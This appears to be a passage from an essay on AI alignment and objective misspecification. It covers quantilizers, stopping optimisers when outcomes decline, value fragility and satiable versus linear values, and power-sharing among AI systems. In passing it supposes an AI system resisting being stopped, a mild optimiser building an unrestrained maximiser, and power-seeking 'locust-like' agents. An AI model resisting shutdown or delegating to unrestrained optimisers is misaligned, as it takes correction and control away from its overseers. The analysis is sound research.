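The designer can calculate this lower limit from the proxy, the correlation and the divergence. At the junction, r is 0.988. A controller that always sends both trains straight has a KL divergence of 1.1 nats from the base distribution and a chi-squared divergence of 2. For a controller that always crashes them, the figures are 6.9 nats and 999. The crash is therefore about six times as far from the base distribution by KL, but about 500 times as far by chi-squared. On the original scale, the formula guarantees a target value of at least 0.86 for the straight run and guarantees nothing for the crash.

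The same formula gives a cautious limit for best-of-n sampling. When scores never tie, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The possible loss therefore grows like √n, as it does in Huang and colleagues' bound, while the best proxy score among n samples grows much more slowly. If proxy scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.95, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.97 standard deviations of the target with about 16 samples and falls to zero by about 140.

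The actual gain could be much larger. If proxy and target were jointly normal, 16 samples would gain 1.7 standard deviations, and more samples would always help. The formula has to allow for the worst errors consistent with the correlation, so a designer who follows it gives up value whenever the errors are milder.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's chill optimisation needs no trusted base distribution and no estimate of the proxy's accuracy. With this approach, people stop the system once they notice a decline, whereas Karwowski and colleagues use a rule to calculate a stopping point that comes before any decline.

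How well this works depends on how long people take to notice the decline and stop the system. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, total value can rise from 6 to 6.58 before the optimiser starts to cut beauty. Suppose people notice the decline once the total has fallen by half a unit. Beauty has then dropped to about 2.1, and the total is still slightly above 6. If beauty falls by one more unit before they stop the system, the total is about 5.3, which is lower than when they started.

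The method also assumes that people can stop the system. An AI system might resist being stopped, though Neth thinks preventing this is arguably easier than building the best proxy for every situation. In public policy, he notes, there may be legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a measure that everyone can see is failing.

Chill optimisation helps against gradual harm, such as a recommender slowly making a community unhappy. It doesn't protect against a sudden disaster, such as a train crash, because there is no earlier sign of decline. A quantilizer limits the chance of a sudden disaster without anyone having to notice a problem first, but it keeps making many small mistakes for as long as it runs. A designer could use both methods.

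### The price of restraint

The cap on rare actions applies to excellent ones too. If one plan in a million would cure a disease, a 1% quantilizer proposes it at most one time in ten thousand. To make that plan likely, q would have to be about one in a million, and an equally rare disaster could then be just as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the same extent that it is more powerful.

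This is too pessimistic where good outcomes are fairly common. At the junction, a quantilizer with q = 1/3 gets nearly all the available value and crashes the trains only 0.3% of the time. Even a demanding task may not require extreme selection. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top 1% of actions average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top millionth average 4.9. Sampling from the top 1% instead of the top millionth gives up 46% of the gain in proxy score, but it makes any harmful action at most a hundred times more likely, rather than up to a million times.

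Losing 46% of the gain might still be too much for a company whose competitors accept no such limit. If the restrained company loses its customers to them, its caution protects few people. Drawing 100 candidates for every answer also takes about 100 times as much computing power as drawing one, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that selection can compete with training a larger model for longer. A commenter there suggested training a second model on the selected answers, so that selection wouldn't be needed for every answer. But if developers repeat the process, the caps multiply. Two rounds at 1% can make a harmful answer 10,000 times as likely, and three rounds a million times.

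How to train an agent to behave like a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. It is easy to sample a hundred short answers from a language model, but not a hundred complete strategies for running a company.

Finally, a mild optimiser might build a strong one. A system that only has to reach some acceptable score could do so by creating a maximiser. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very rare in its base distribution. Whether it is rare depends on what people normally do. If one plan in a million hands the task to an unrestrained optimiser, a 1% quantilizer will choose such a plan at most one time in ten thousand. But if people routinely delegate work to the most capable AI system they can get, such plans may make up 1% of the base distribution. If they also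 score highest, the quantilizer would choose one every time. Designers could remove these plans from the base distribution, provided they can recognise them, including those that begin with ordinary programming.

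## How much loss still counts as a good outcome, and by whose values?

A quantilizer gives up some of the best outcomes to make the worst ones less likely. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good an outcome has to be to count as acceptable. Raising that threshold shrinks the safe set even if the objectives and the optimiser stay the same. Laidlaw and colleagues set the threshold at the value of the base policy, so a result passes if people end up no worse off than under that policy. Measuring from the best available outcome is far stricter, especially for the long-term future, where the best outcome may be enormously better than anything people have today.

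Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, propose a scale for comparing futures. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, achieved only if things go exceptionally well, has a value of 1. Gambles between these two define the values in between, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. They call a future *mostly great* if it scores above 0.5 and *near-best* if it scores above 0.9.

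Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, war has ended, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would surely prefer it to the present world, yet an illustrative table gives it 0.8 on two moral views and 0.0001 on a third. As *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, even a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could contain joy and freedom that far exceed all the good people have achieved so far. An objective that reliably led to a common-sense utopia would be in the safe set if the threshold were today's world, but far outside it if the threshold were 0.5 and the low score were right.

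### Satiable and linear values

The two scores assume different relationships between resources and value. Values are *linear* if each additional well-used galaxy adds as much value as the one before. They are *satiable* if a modest amount of resources provides nearly all the possible value.

Suppose an AI system gives people the Milky Way, where they build an ideal society, and fills every other galaxy it can reach with something worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion. By linear values, this outcome is worth one 20-billionth of the best feasible future, so it falls below even a threshold of one in a billion.

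An example of satiable values is the formula 1 − 0.2^s, where s is the number of star systems with flourishing societies. One such system is worth 0.8, and two are worth 0.96. The whole Milky Way is worth so close to 1 that losing the other galaxies hardly matters, and this outcome easily passes a threshold of 0.9.

The kind of value also determines which risks are worth taking. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The last two columns use their illustrative values, where −1 is the worst feasible future.

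| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia | Linear value | Satiable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Someone with linear values should choose the ambitious option, while someone with satiable values should choose the cautious one. If the value of good outcomes is capped but the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, the ambitious option scores about −999.

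Someone unsure which values are right has to put them on a common scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the ranking. Giving extinction 0 and the best feasible future 1 under every view favours caution. But astronomers discovered around the 1920s that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, that discovery should have cut the weight of linear values to less than a billionth of what it had been, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd. They think more plausible methods give linear values more influence over choices among good futures, though they don't argue strongly for any particular method.

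### The case for a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, even among those where people avoid catastrophe and get most of what they want for themselves. Past societies practised slavery and subjugated women, and the wrong often wasn't obvious even to the victims. A rich and peaceful future could contain an equally serious mistake that nobody notices.

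Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe choice that most reasonable moral views would rate as great. For example, treating digital minds as property could be a moral disaster if those minds matter, but giving each of them a vote could also be a disaster if human values are especially important and digital voters soon outnumber humans. Or people might fill the universe with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. This future is close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but it may lose almost all possible value if the other goods matter too.

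They model this by multiplying several independent factors, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so a low score on any one makes the product low. With five factors, the average future scores 0.03 and one in a thousand scores above 0.48. About 1.5% reach half that level, 0.24.

The model's result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get one factor right may well get the others right too. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the top one in a thousand. The model also draws its errors from the whole range, so we can learn little from it about objectives that are nearly correct. Five factors at 0.99 each multiply to about 0.95, and it would take 69 such factors to bring the product down to about 0.5. The model may be too optimistic in another respect. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*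 objects that no factor can be negative, although people could easily create a future worse than extinction.

Linear values make the target narrow even without such a model, because a mostly great future then has to use most of the reachable resources well. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to produce far more value per unit of resources than almost all others, just as a few experiences in a life seem much better than the rest.

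Satiable values might seem to widen the target, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think they usually don't. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, then humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. A tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so the values are linear in practice. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how one adds up good and bad:

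- *Separately*: apply the formula 1 − 0.2^s to the good star systems and to the bad ones, then subtract. A civilisation that fills the reachable universe but contains one star system of misery scores 0.2 instead of 1.
- *Jointly*: subtract the bad star systems from the good ones, then apply the formula. The same civilisation scores almost exactly 1.

Joint addition gives a wide target. But under it, a million galaxies of flourishing and a million galaxies of misery cancel out to a score of 0, and adding one happy star system raises the score to 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this jump so strange that they favour separate addition, which gives a narrow target. Separate addition also has a strange result, because one unhappy star system among 20 billion galaxies cancels four fifths of all the value. For a reader who finds both results implausible, the jump is little reason to accept the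 narrow target.

People can be likely to hit even a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, notes that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers designed them. Still, MacAskill's rough view in Forethought's *Better Futures* is that if humanity survives this century, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.

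### Very different futures that are all acceptable

Another approach is to ask which objectives avoid disaster. Suppose an AI system gives some weight to people's preferences and the rest to their pleasure. Changing the weight on preferences from 10% to 90% would change the future enormously, but arguably every result in that range would be acceptable, because people would be reasonably happy and get much of what they wanted. The danger is in giving either one little or no weight. People might then be blissful but have no say in anything, or get everything they choose and be miserable.

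On this view, the aim is an *adequate* outcome, one far better than a random objective would produce, and insisting on an exact value of q isn't worth risking the future. A critic can ask why 5%, for example, is far enough from zero. If moving q to 5% halves the value of the future by the correct standard, the mistake is as bad as a 50% risk of extinction.

To make the disagreement precise, suppose the system divides one unit of resources, giving a share q to preferences and the rest to pleasure. Let the target be √(q(1 − q)), so that an equal division is best and neither good is worth anything without the other.

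| Share of the best value required | Acceptable range of q |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% to 72% |
| 50% | 7% to 93% |
| 40% | 4% to 96% |

At q = 5%, the outcome is worth 44% of the best one. The critic is right that this is a large loss, and the defender is right that a wide range of weights avoids anything worse. They disagree about how much loss still counts as a good outcome. The range would be narrower if value fell faster away from the middle, and nobody knows how fast it falls for real human values.

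The defender can also answer that no particular q is correct. People's preferences are vague and partly contradictory, and people usually mind losing something they value more than they welcome having more of it. So it makes sense to give every important preference some weight, and the critic has no exact target from which to measure the loss.

### Are other people's values close enough?

Carlsmith points out in *An Even Deeper Atheism* that nothing in the argument for value fragility applies only to machines. If a strong optimiser with a slightly wrong objective is ruinous, a person with slightly different values might be ruinous too, given the same power to optimise.

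Yudkowsky counts endless repetition of one perfect experience, or happiness without contact with reality, as the loss of nearly all value. Carlsmith has friends who endorse such futures. If they still endorsed them after reflection, their ideal future would be almost worthless to Yudkowsky. Similarly, classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. The two groups have much in common, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

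Carlsmith describes the idea that reflection would bring people's values together as a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system's values to change unpredictably as it resolves conflicts among its messy motives, because contact with the world corrects false beliefs but not goals. Human motives are messy too, so this reasoning, taken to its limit, would leave a person unable to trust anyone with the future, including a later self who had read a book or fallen in love.

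Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him needs to explain why small differences between people are tolerable, and the same explanation might apply to some AI systems. For instance, if people's selfish wants are satiable and leave most resources for wider concerns, designers could try to make an AI system's wants satiable too.

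### A brother with great power

Ordinary affection offers a counterexample to the claim that strong optimisation always ruins an imperfectly represented target. A man who loves his brother has only a rough and partly mistaken idea of what his brother values. If the claim were true, the man would, once he became powerful enough, bring about a future his brother deeply regretted. He is confident that he wouldn't. Either his concern for his brother is somehow perfect, or he is wrong about himself, or the claim is too strong.

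Evolution selected heavily for care between relatives, which explains where the man's concern for his brother came from, but not how it keeps working in a modern world so unlike the one it evolved in. A better explanation is that he wants his brother to get what the brother himself wants. If he learns that he has misunderstood those wishes, he has a reason to change course, and Christiano hopes a corrigible system would do the same. The man also has no need to rate a trillion plans and carry out the highest-rated one. He would avoid such a search because he knows it would favour plans he had misjudged.

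But introspection is weak evidence about how someone would use extreme power. Few five-year-olds could predict what they will want as adults. The man's sense of whether his brother is content is also a proxy, and with enough power he could satisfy it by changing his brother until his brother approved of everything. A medieval king who sincerely loved his family might have used unlimited power to force his religion on them for their own good.

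Relatives can ordinarily argue, refuse or leave, and this corrects much mistaken kindness. With a superintelligent brother, that correction would work only if he kept listening when nobody could make him. He might also treat his brother well and neglect billions of strangers. The example is therefore good evidence that rough concern for someone can be enough when that person can push back, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when they can't.

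### Several reasonable targets

All these comparisons assume that a person has true values and that one can measure a proxy's distance from them. But brains don't contain a written utility function. To infer values from what people say and do, an observer has to decide what counts as part of the person, which answer to believe when the person's answers change from day to day, and which choices are mistakes. A model in which a smoker wants cigarettes and one in which the smoker is failing to quit can both fit the same behaviour, but they lead to different targets.

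People also have preferences about how others should interpret them, and these can rule out some interpretations. For example, an addict may want helpers to ignore the craving. But an observer has to infer these preferences too, and they can conflict. Several reasonable interpretations may remain, with no neutral way to choose among them.

This limits what any theorem about distance can guarantee. If two reasonable interpretations differ by D on some outcome, every proxy is wrong about that outcome by at least D/2 according to one of them. The 2ε bound then allows a loss of D or more under that interpretation.

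Some outcomes may still be good under both interpretations. Suppose one interpretation gives preferences 30% of the weight and pleasure 70%, so that its target is q^0.3·(1 − q)^0.7, where q is the share of resources devoted to preferences. The other reverses the weights. Fully optimising either target produces 71% of the best value according to the other, while dividing resources equally produces 92% according to both. Some divisions therefore meet a 90% threshold under both interpretations, but none meets a 95% threshold.

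Having no single target therefore rules out a very demanding standard more clearly than it rules out safety. Designers can look for outcomes that are good under every reasonable interpretation, and avoid situations where the interpretations differ sharply. This is hard because strong optimisation tends to create unfamiliar situations, where interpretations that fit the same past behaviour are most likely to differ.

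### Concern for others and shared power

A system that cares even slightly about people's values for their own sake can be much safer than one that doesn't. If human values are satiable, the system could satisfy them by giving people one galaxy in 20 billion, and it would lose almost nothing by its own standards. If human values are linear in resources, the same slight concern would be worth almost nothing to people. In both cases, the system has to understand what people want and care about that, rather than about its own idea of what is good for them.

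Dividing power among many agents is another possible safeguard. Carlsmith suggests that the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power, since human societies have never relied on everyone having the same values. They use laws, incentives and checks on authority, so people rarely have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. A commenter on his essay adds that ordinary population growth adds people with different values, yet probably leaves everyone better off through trade and innovation. Adding billions of agents who would steal or kill whenever they could get away with it would be very different, because most people obey shared norms and care somewhat about one another.

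Whether shared power helps also depends on the kind of value. Suppose ten AI systems each have an independent 30% chance of having the right values, and a system with the wrong values does nothing worthwhile. Either one system takes control of all the reachable galaxies, or all ten share them equally.

| Result | One system in control | Ten systems sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable values: chance of a near-best future | 30% | 97% |
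| Linear values: chance of at least half the best value | 30% | 15% |
| Linear values: average share of the best value | 30% | 30% |

If ten systems split the galaxies equally, instead of one system controlling them all, whether the result is better depends on the values used to judge it. Under satiable values, where extra resources eventually stop adding value, one good system with a tenth of the galaxies is enough. Under linear values, where value grows in proportion to resources, sharing leaves the average unchanged but makes a mostly great future less likely, because at least five of the ten systems have to be right.

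The 97% figure depends on the systems making independent errors. If developers train all ten systems on similar data in similar ways, the systems may share a mistake. The calculation also assumes that no bad system produces an outcome worse than worthless. If one of them filled its galaxies with suffering, anyone who counts good and bad separately could still regard the whole future as a disaster.

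Bargaining can improve on an equal division when agents want different things. An agent that cares about the next thousand years could give distant galaxies to one that doesn't mind waiting, in exchange for nearby resources. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn in *Convergence and Compromise* that threats could cancel or reverse such gains, because anyone who can destroy something an agent badly wants can extort that agent.

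Agents with good values also have to keep their share. Carlsmith argues that good agents need enough power to protect themselves, and people may have little to offer or threaten with if AI systems become vastly stronger. In a later talk, Carlsmith worries that agents who care about beauty or preventing suffering could lose out to "locust-like" ones that pursue only growth and power. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, and so puts the expected loss from ignoring this danger at about 20% of the future's value.
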